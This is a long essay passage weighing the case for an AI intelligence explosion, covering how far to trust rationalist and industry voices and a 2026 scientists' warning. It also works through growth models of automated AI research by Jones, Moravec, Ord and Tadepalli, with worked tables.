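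Readers of that post suggested some exceptions. A compulsive liar's word is evidence against what he says, which is Klement's worse-than-unreliable case. I know of no sign that rationalists are that bad about technology. Brennan notes that they were among the first to warn about the dangers of AI, and that they have been most clearly right about events in the outside world rather than human nature. Another reader pointed out that if many people badly want to find evidence for a claim, and years of searching turn up very little, the failure counts against the claim and could lower an estimate below its starting point. This would be a fair argument against the singularity if the search had failed, but only the research record can show whether it has.

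The woman also has to check where her original 20 per cent came from. If she got it from friends in the same circle, she has to discount it too.

It can also be tempting to count believers. Hundreds of clever people in one community expect AI to transform the world, and surely that is better evidence than one clever person's opinion. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, shows when it is and when it isn't. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Call the guru X, a follower Y and the claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is

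[P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X if H is false)]

A blind follower agrees with the guru every time, so the second fraction is 1 divided by 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The fraction is still one if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong. The woman at 20 per cent would be justified in moving to 80 per cent if she heard from two experts who had reached their views separately, each with a ratio of four. If she heard from one such expert and a thousand followers, she would be justified in moving only to 50 per cent.

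Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can add evidence for a belief. The second person might have reached the belief by another route, such as a separate experiment. Or they might have heard the first person's reasons, looked hard for flaws the first had missed, and been ready to disagree on finding one. Many rationalists took their views on AI from the same few essays, and some also shared houses and employers, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests. It is probably still some evidence, because the community, unlike a guru's followers, has open disputes about AI, including Hanson's long argument with Yudkowsky.

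The history of these groups justifies some caution. It is a reason not to defer to a member just because he seems to have thought about AI for longer than anyone else, since several of the groups went wrong through that sort of deference. It is also a reason to examine the assumptions that all members share, because members are unlikely to test them. One of these is that a sufficiently intelligent system could get around almost any practical obstacle. An outsider should treat a claim as unchecked if only insiders have checked it. An estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves is much easier to trust, because a statistician with no ties to the community can reproduce it from public data.

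Long and ingenious arguments need the same care. A commenter on Boudry's essay imagined a world in which an intelligent person could argue equally well for either side of a question, but only people already committed to one side bother to argue. In that world, a strong-looking argument is no evidence for its conclusion. Readers who can't check the premises can at least look for a capable opponent. Goldman suggests watching whether one side keeps answering the other's objections while its own go unanswered, but he warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are.

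### Radium, rockets and animal magnetism

The forum commenter who defended the idea of a singularity compared it with radioactivity. In the early twentieth century some doctors prescribed radium, apparently because it was exciting. Eben Byers, an American industrialist, drank about 1,400 bottles of a radium tonic and died of it in 1932. Later enthusiasts wanted reactors in cars and aircraft and gave little thought to the weight of the shielding, while other people were certain that every nuclear plant would end in disaster. Radioactivity was real even though all of these people were foolish about it. The commenter added, fairly, that nuclear power also turned out to have sharp limits, despite its admirers' enthusiasm.

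The comparison with bottled radioactive products shows that a thing can be real even if its believers are foolish. It isn't evidence that a singularity is plausible, because physicists had measured radioactivity before anyone sold those products. A closer parallel would be a technology that didn't yet exist when strange beliefs grew up around it.

Spaceflight proved possible even though some of its early advocates also held implausible beliefs. Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian, taught that humanity's common task was to raise all of its dead by scientific means, which nobody has yet done, and settle them on other worlds. His followers became known as the cosmists. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who studied as a teenager in the library where Fyodorov worked, held mystical beliefs, including that atoms could feel. In 1903 he published the equation that relates a rocket's gain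 in speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that is fuel. Engineers still use it, and people first reached space in 1961.

Jack Parsons was stranger still, but his occult practices had no effect on whether his rocket fuel burned. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1942 he devised a solid fuel, made from asphalt and potassium perchlorate, that engineers could pour into a mould. He also led a lodge devoted to the occultist Aleister Crowley. In 1946 he spent weeks on rituals to summon a goddess, with help from L. Ron Hubbard, who later founded Scientology.

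There are plenty of examples on the other side. In 1780s Paris, Franz Mesmer claimed to cure the sick by directing an invisible fluid that he called animal magnetism, and his disciples paid large fees to join a society that taught the secret. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in California because they expected a spacecraft travelling behind a comet to collect them.

I picked these cases because they are well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often odd groups form around true and false claims. That would require listing the technologies people once expected, including the many forgotten ones, and counting how many attracted such groups. But the cases do suggest that testing a claim directly is a better way to settle whether it is true. In 1784 a royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier investigated animal magnetism.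 One of Mesmer's disciples magnetised a single tree in Franklin's garden, and a boy who was supposed to be sensitive to the fluid walked among the trees blindfolded and fainted at the wrong one. The commissioners learned much more from this test than they could have from studying the society's fees and secrecy.

### The resemblance to religion

A more thoughtful version of the cult argument compares the singularity with religion. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity the "rapture of the geeks" and described a conference of believers as a revival meeting. He noted that Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and to bring back the dead, including his father.

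In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both describe a corrupt present, an imminent transformation, and new and better bodies in a perfected world. In *Future of AI 5* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence described a faith he called "Singularism", in which the day of judgment is the moment when machines begin to create more intelligent machines, heaven is eternal life as an uploaded mind, and hell is death by robot. He credited the philosopher Luciano Floridi with a similar comparison a year earlier. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned writer, argues that technology billionaires have adopted a profitable belief in salvation through technology, which promises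 to overcome every limit, including death.

These criticisms contain a serious argument. People fear death and like to think that they live at the turning point of history. For at least two thousand years, these feelings have led them to predict that the world is about to change completely, and the predictions have repeatedly failed. The singularity appeals strongly to the same feelings. We should therefore expect people to believe in it whether or not it is coming, so its popularity is not evidence for it. Given the record of earlier predictions, we should also start with a very low probability for this one.

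Klement describes people who argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many hold it. A critic may offer a better explanation, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform, without committing a fallacy. That reply defeats the argument but doesn't show that the belief is false. The same reply can be made to anyone who says that so many brilliant people can't be wrong about the singularity.

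The poor record is harder to assess because it depends on which past predictions are comparable. The singularity resembles the failed apocalypses if it is understood as a promise of eternal life, but if it is understood as a claim that a technology will speed up its own development, it resembles machine tools that made better machine tools and the computers that engineers have used for decades to design faster computers. Those technologies did help improve themselves, though none of them set off runaway progress. I can't see a neutral way to choose between these comparisons, and it may be fairest to give some weight to both.

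Pointing out that an intelligence explosion resembles a religious apocalypse also doesn't test the proposed mechanism. People who expect an intelligence explosion describe a feedback process whose parts an outsider could measure, which the prophets of earlier apocalypses did not. Any step in that process could fail, but a critic has to say which one and why, and the similarity to the Book of Revelation doesn't help with that.

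Horgan did offer such an argument. Kurzweil had said that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design fits into a genome that compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained very little from it. This was a good objection to Kurzweil's hopes for understanding the brain and defeating death. It is much weaker against an intelligence explosion today, since AI companies have built their systems by training them on data rather than by copying the brain.

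The resemblance to religion is more useful for deciding which beliefs about the singularity to distrust. People in any century would wish for or dread immortality, resurrection and a final judgment, and someone could reject all three and still expect very fast technological change. The cosmists were right to expect space travel but wrong to expect that the dead would be resurrected. A sceptic who noticed how religious they sounded would have done well to doubt resurrection more than space travel.

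Lawrence's main complaint was that talk of a singularity took attention away from present problems. His example was an agreement that gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients of a London hospital trust, who were not consulted. His complaint could be right even if a singularity is coming. He also judged in 2016 that AI was a long way from human intelligence, and that the best Go-playing program was good only at Go. That was fair at the time, but it is no guide to the systems of 2026.

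### Who gains from saying it

Horgan ended by wondering whether Kurzweil still believed in the singularity or was only using it to sell books, lectures, health supplements and university courses that cost up to $25,000. If Kurzweil would have made the same predictions whether or not they were true, the fact that he made them isn't evidence for or against them.

AI companies have a far larger interest in the claim. A company that may be about to build a self-improving machine can justify almost any amount of investment, and can attract staff who want to be there when it happens. These companies may all be sincere, but Goldman points out that interests can distort an honest expert's judgment as well as tempt a dishonest one to lie, and that a whole field may habitually exaggerate its findings to protect its funding. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per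 cent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies put their money into more promising drugs. Even so, a company's good news about its own product is weak evidence, because the company would probably have found good news anyway.

For the same reason, bad news from a company is unusually strong evidence. If OpenAI or Anthropic announced that automated research had stopped producing gains, that would count for more than the same statement from a lifelong sceptic.

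People also gain by denying the claim. Huang, who calls the singularity "made up", runs a company that sells the chips that AI runs on. A government that took an intelligence explosion seriously might limit who could buy those chips, or how many one customer could use together. Huang may well be right, but he would have commercial reasons to say this even if he were wrong. An official who has promised voters growth from AI, or who would have to find the money for a regulator, has a motive to call the dangers imaginary. Writers who made their names as debunkers have reputations to protect. A company can have motives both to make the claim and to deny it, if it wants to convince investors that its systems will soon improve themselves but doesn't want regulators to believe this.

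Goldman thinks it reasonable, if you have no other information and only one of two experts has something to gain, to trust the other more. That rule seldom helps much in the argument over the singularity, because so many of the best-informed people on both sides have a stake in it.

### The scientists' warning of September 2026

The same caution applies to people no one would call cultists. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned that automating AI research might soon set off an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of Anthropic's founders.

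When a newspaper implied that the singularity deserved respect because accomplished people believed in it, Horgan answered that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists too, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He is right that eminence proves nothing, but a distinguished Catholic physicist has no special knowledge of resurrection, whereas Hinton and Bengio know a great deal about how AI systems learn. Their opinion should carry some weight with a lay reader, though probably less on how quickly research yields results when machines do it, which is as much a question for economists. One of the authors, Anton Korinek, is an economist, though he also has a post at Anthropic.

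The 22 names on one paper are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because the authors looked at the same studies and agreed on one text. Some work at GovAI and Forethought, research organisations with roots in effective altruism, so the group is not wholly independent of the communities in question. Others, such as Barto, made their careers in universities long before those communities existed. If some authors began as doubters and checked the reasoning for themselves, their agreement adds some evidence by Goldman's standard, but a list of authors can't show who did.

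Four of the paper's 22 authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and the paper relies in part on figures that the companies published about their own work. But it also recommends measures that would cost these companies money and limit their freedom, such as compulsory reporting, outside auditors and ways to slow automated research down. People don't usually advertise a product by asking the government to restrain it. This is only partly reassuring, because strict rules can suit a company that expects to cope with them better than its rivals, and the paper warns that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every developer except a favoured one.

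Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that, according to Chan and colleagues, AI models that automate their own improvement "will create" such an explosion, but later in the article that they consider it far from certain. The second account is much closer to the paper, in which Chan and colleagues write that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible, and call that evidence mixed and in places indirect. A reader who defers to them should therefore become more confident that the possibility is serious, but not that an explosion is coming. They also say that much of the data needed to settle the question exists only inside the AI companies, so for now even the most eminent outsiders are partly relying on what the companies tell them.

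## How AI could speed up its own development

Good did not say how much each round of self-improvement would add or how long it would take. Later researchers have written equations for both, in which fairly small changes in two numbers make the difference between an explosion and a slowdown.

### Once round the loop

The loop starts when AI systems do research that people used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing which change to a training method to try next. Some of that work yields more efficient algorithms. With the same chips, a company can then run more copies of a model at once, if the improvement is in how models run, or produce a more capable model, if it is in how they are trained. Either way, the company gains research labour without hiring anyone, and can use it to find the next improvement sooner.

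Computers have long helped engineers design faster computers without setting off an intelligence explosion. Faster chips help engineers but don't replace them. Chan and colleagues think AI software could be different because AI would do a growing share of the research itself, so each improvement would speed up more of the process that produced it.

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would give a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies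 employ thousands. The calculation assumes AI systems that match expert researchers at the whole job and cost no more to run than today's. It also counts only labour, and 20 million researchers would not make progress thousands of times as fast as a few thousand do.

### Loops through chips and money

The software loop is the fastest of several. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates its main delay at about three months, the time it takes to train a new frontier model. In a second loop, AI designs better chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but they would need roughly a year to make as many chips as already exist. In a third loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years per factory.

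Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate software work first, then chip design, then chip production. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip design relies more on knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and its experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production would need robots far better than today's.

The slower loops may be more likely to sustain an acceleration. Robots that could build everything needed to make more robots could keep doubling their numbers without any new ideas, at least until materials ran short. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about an even chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, and the chip-production loop about 80 per cent. These estimates are judgements that leave out regulation and war, but they imply that an explosion could still come later if the software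 loop stalled.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop through revenue. Better AI earns more revenue, the company spends it on chips, and the chips are used to train better models, run more experiments and power more AI researchers. Individual companies already benefit from this loop, but its speed is limited by how fast customers pay and suppliers deliver. Because the loop adds compute, it also can't by itself produce self-sustaining acceleration as defined earlier. Most of the equations therefore hold compute constant and describe what better software could do alone.

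### From a loop to an equation

The starting point is the simple growth equation introduced earlier:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A now stands for algorithmic efficiency, and ^ means "to the power of". If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the previous one. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took (half, if r is 2), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

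This equation gives no reason to expect one value of r over another. For that, researchers turn to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers working at the same time often pursue the same ideas and have to coordinate, so Jones assumed that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 52 per cent faster.

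The other exponent, β (beta), measures how much harder ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's percentage growth rate falls by about 24 per cent each time A doubles. With any positive β, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology had grown steadily because the number of researchers had kept growing.

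In AI, researchers can be software. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C × A. Put that into Jones's equation, hold the compute C fixed, and the result is

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent now includes λ because each gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour from each improvement more than offsets the added difficulty of finding the next one.

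In Ord's paper, r stands for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. This ratio is also called the returns to research effort, the percentage gain in efficiency from a one per cent rise in cumulative research effort. The exponent and the ratio usually have different values, but both pass one when λ equals β.

### A worked case

Suppose AI takes over all the research when efficiency is tripling every year. That rate is plausible. Most of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect are between threefold and tenfold a year, though one group found only 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting level if it kept tripling every year, and under two versions of the equation that differ only in β.

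| Years after AI takes over | Steady tripling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 217 | 13 |
| 4 | 81 | 38,000 | 23 |

With β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the returns to research effort are 1.5. The first doubling of efficiency takes about seven months, and each later one takes 87 per cent as long as the one before. Because the doublings keep getting shorter, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. After about 4.1 years, efficiency is 100,000 times its starting level and its growth rate is ten times the initial rate, so a year of progress at the old rate takes about five weeks. For about the first year, though, the curve is hard to distinguish from steady tripling.

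With β at 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 and the returns are 0.75. Efficiency keeps rising forever, but its growth rate falls, reaching half its initial value after about 4.6 years. By then efficiency has risen 32-fold, compared with 148-fold if the tripling had continued.

The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If efficiency initially grew tenfold a year, the faster version would reach infinity after about 2.2 years. If λ were 0.5 instead of 0.6, it would take about nine years, because halving the gap between λ and β doubles the wait. Existing estimates of the returns to research effort are too rough to distinguish between such cases.

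The table also leaves out any jump in labour when AI takes over. If automation gave a company ten times as much research labour overnight, then with λ at 0.6 progress would immediately be about four times as fast. The faster version would reach infinity in a little over a year. In the slower version, progress would still slow down but would take about 3.4 years to fall back to the old rate, and by then efficiency would have risen a thousandfold instead of 42-fold. Davidson and colleagues also accept that an intelligence explosion could happen without further acceleration if replacing people with AI made progress fast enough to begin with.

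### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec (1999) tried out similar equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If only humans produce knowledge, and do so at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it does under Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips doubling in computing power every couple of years. If computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then their speed goes to infinity at a definite date.

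Moravec thought the most realistic model was one that added the contributions of humans and computers. In this model, computer speed grows exponentially for a long time, while humans do nearly all the work, and heads towards infinity only once the computers' contribution overtakes theirs. An observer in the early period would see an ordinary exponential trend, so a steady past trend is weak evidence against a later explosion.

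He also conceded that his first assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He weakened the assumption step by step to see when the infinity would disappear. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential, but he was surprised to find that the infinity returns if computing power rises as the square of knowledge.

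Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put the result more neatly. If the speed of growth is A raised to the power 1 + 1/n, and A starts at 1, then A reaches infinity at time n. As the exponent gets closer to 1, the date recedes but never goes away. (The faster column of the table follows the same curve with n equal to 5, apart from the units of time.)

These results show that the infinity doesn't depend on one particular formula. But Moravec's combined equation adds what computers discover to what humans discover, so the computers never have to wait for a human to finish something. The equation also treats progress as continuous.

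### Each turn of the loop takes time

In August 2026 Ord showed that it matters a great deal whether the equations treat improvement as continuous. In a continuous equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but in reality a company has to finish a better model and put it to work before the model can help. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* had already named retraining time as one of two main obstacles to a software explosion, along with the limit that fixed compute puts on the number of experiments. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and asked how the mathematics changes when it isn't zero.

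Suppose every turn takes a year and adds A² to A. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five years. A grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date because a finite number of turns have each added a finite amount. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

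Ord proved that growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold. One, which he calls the Zeno condition, is that the times taken by all the turns add up to a finite total. The total can grow without limit even if the turns shrink towards zero, as happens when the nth turn takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on). If each turn instead takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on), infinitely many turns fit into two years.

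The other condition is that the gains add up without limit. This is easy to meet, since adding 1 to A on each turn is enough. A loop with modest gains can therefore reach infinity in a finite time if its turns shorten fast enough, but a loop whose turns stay the same length cannot, however large its gains.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a loop in which each cycle takes less time than the last. He assumed that the work of human computer scientists halved the cost of computing every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, the cost would halve every two years, and cheaper computing would then buy still more artificial scientists. In his equations, the process reached infinity in anywhere from under five years to more than twenty, depending on how much money people invested.

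Ord retells the idea in a simpler form, in which AI researchers work on speeding up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. This version meets the Zeno condition because the generation time halves with each doubling.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, about the time it takes to train a frontier model. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, so after 3.75 years the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every three months. At four years, when their speed would have become infinite without the three-month minimum, they are 32 times as fast. After ten years, they have doubled 29 times and are more than 500 million times as fast, compared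 with 32 times if their speed had kept doubling every two years. With the minimum, speed never becomes infinite, but it still grows exponentially, eventually doubling eight times as often as at the start.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and repeated rewriting would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Better methods of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

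Ord's result also affects how to interpret data on AI progress. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on for a year, ending about 310 times as high as it began. In the simple power equation, growth of this kind always leads to infinity, but in other equations it may not. He adds that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Measurements can still show that progress is accelerating, which is more relevant to whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

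### Short of infinity

The equations can still be useful for the period before they fail. An exponential equation describes bacteria in a fresh dish well until food or space runs short, and by then there are an enormous number of them. Solomonoff took this view of his own model, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down and that "infinity is a bit high". He still thought it very likely that the scientific workforce, human and artificial, would grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years the model took to reach infinity in his main example.

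How much growth the feedback loop produces depends on which limit it reaches. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That estimate is very uncertain, but even a much lower limit would allow a great deal of progress.

The time limit would probably matter sooner. In the faster version of the worked case, efficiency would reach 10 trillion times its starting level about four days before the equation reaches infinity, and no company can train its models over and over in a few days. Suppose instead that each turn took three months and could at most double efficiency. Real growth would begin to fall behind the equation after about 2.7 years, when efficiency was roughly a hundred times its starting level, and would continue at 16-fold a year. That is only about two and a half times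 the starting pace, which is hardly an explosion. If each turn could multiply efficiency by ten, the limit would be 10,000-fold a year, more than eight times the starting pace. Knowing the minimum length of a turn is therefore of little use without also knowing how much a single turn can raise efficiency.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion might pass through several phases. At first, human researchers would drive exponential growth. As AI took over, the generation time would fall and growth would speed up. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then eventually flatten out as improvements ran out. The equations that lead to infinity would fit only the second phase. He also notes that a constant speed-up could be dangerous even without an explosive curve. If AI made research ten times as fast and no faster, each year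 would bring a decade of progress.

Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system's success rate reaches 100 per cent. METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity, for example, or be poor at learning from experience.

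### More workers or better ones

A stands for efficiency in the worked case, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He says that nobody who uses such a model has yet described an explosion of intelligence. There could be far more AI researchers at the end than at the start without any of them being cleverer. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive.

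That is reasonable if AI can do all of the research from the beginning, but otherwise counting labour may overstate the speed-up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

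Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. In the strictest case, research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the human staff still have to do the other tenth, however efficient AI becomes. They can concentrate on it entirely, so research can go at most ten times as fast as before. If AI learns to do 99 per cent of the tasks, the limit rises to a hundred times. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, which raises these limits but doesn't remove them.

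Improving capability can't sustain an acceleration by itself either. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks, and the total supply of labour stays the same. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. Acceleration can last only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one doesn't make up for slow improvement in the other.

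Tadepalli acknowledges that, within a single task, the model still treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing more of it. That seems acceptable for routine coding but much less so for choosing a research direction, where one good proposal may be worth more than a thousand mediocre ones.

Counting labour can also underestimate progress. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share all their information in complete detail, while two scientists can exchange only words. Chan and colleagues similarly note that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, a gain in capability could increase progress by more than the equations predict. Overestimates and underestimates both come from assuming that research labour is uniform and that companies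 can measure it by quantity.

If AI is better at some kinds of improvement than others, the acceleration could also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI is likely to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least with those that take many, such as a new design for the model itself. Suppose that two processes each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, overall efficiency would at most double. Growth might look explosive up to that limit, but it would stop soon afterwards unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

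Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI systems could in principle become excellent at improving algorithms while progressing much more slowly in other practical work, for instance because there was too little data to learn it from.

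## What could slow or stop the feedback

Better AI gives a company more research labour, but this speeds up research only if nothing else holds it back. Chan and colleagues name four possible obstacles: ideas get harder to find, experiments and training use up compute and data, AI may be unable to do some of the work, and some steps take months however many researchers a company has. An obstacle could prevent an intelligence explosion without halting progress, either by making each round of improvement require more research effort than the last one made available, or by capping the speed-up at a few times today's pace.

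### Ideas that get harder to find

Computer chips are the standard example of diminishing returns. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips about every two years, but it needed far more money and people to do so. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that research productivity in the field fell eighteen-fold, according to Harris's summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. AI research has also used up some easy gains that can't be repeated. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

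The eighteen-fold fall does not rule out an explosion. Over those 43 years research effort rose about 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chips went through about 21 doublings. The industry therefore got roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. In the terms used for AI, its returns to research effort were about five, well above the threshold of one. Effort here means spending, which includes equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. Chip progress still didn't explode, because better chips didn't replace the people designing them.

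To estimate the returns for AI, researchers compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of effort. If efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, the returns are about 1.6. If both triple, the returns are exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses existing estimates of efficiency growth in three fields, with the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Its central estimates are about 1.3 for computer vision (90 per cent interval 0.7 to 2.1), 1.2 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (0.4 to 2.7), and 1.9 for language models (1.1 to 3.2). Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1.

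Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work that went into it. Ho and Whitfill suspect that broader counts would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise the estimated returns. Chan and colleagues explain why the estimates may instead be too high. Companies were adding compute very quickly in the same years, and some algorithmic improvements work well only with a lot of it, so gains attributed to better ideas may have come partly from more chips. The returns would then be lower once compute stopped growing.

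These estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Tadepalli started from an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by more than two-thirds each year. That estimate came from a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, then divided the result by the growth in AI companies' staff. This gave returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

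Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and 49 per cent of the runs led to an explosion. That isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence and the model leaves out compute for experiments. The most informative result is that the outcome depended heavily on one input, the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

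Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if Ho and Whitfill's average figures held and nothing else slowed it. Training efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. Each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

That calculation uses an average of 1.40 for λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, so doubling the researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1. The table shows the results for lower values of λ, and for Tadepalli's lower returns.

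| Returns to research effort | λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.39 | 1.0 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.6 | 3 years | a millionfold |
| 1.07 | 1.0 | 7½ years | 15 orders of magnitude |

In the last row, progress accelerates by itself, but so slowly that few would call it an explosion. It might also stop when software reaches its effective limits, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the level at full automation. Returns above one are therefore not enough for a fast explosion. However, the table leaves out the jump in labour when AI takes over, which would shorten all four times.

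### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test ideas mainly by training models, which requires chips. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run experiments. Or they might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, so that the company needed fewer chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, more labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below one, compute sets a ceiling on what labour can achieve, and at zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute. The next table shows how much a company's research effort would grow if labour increased and compute didn't, assuming the two inputs contribute equally at the start.

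| Elasticity | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

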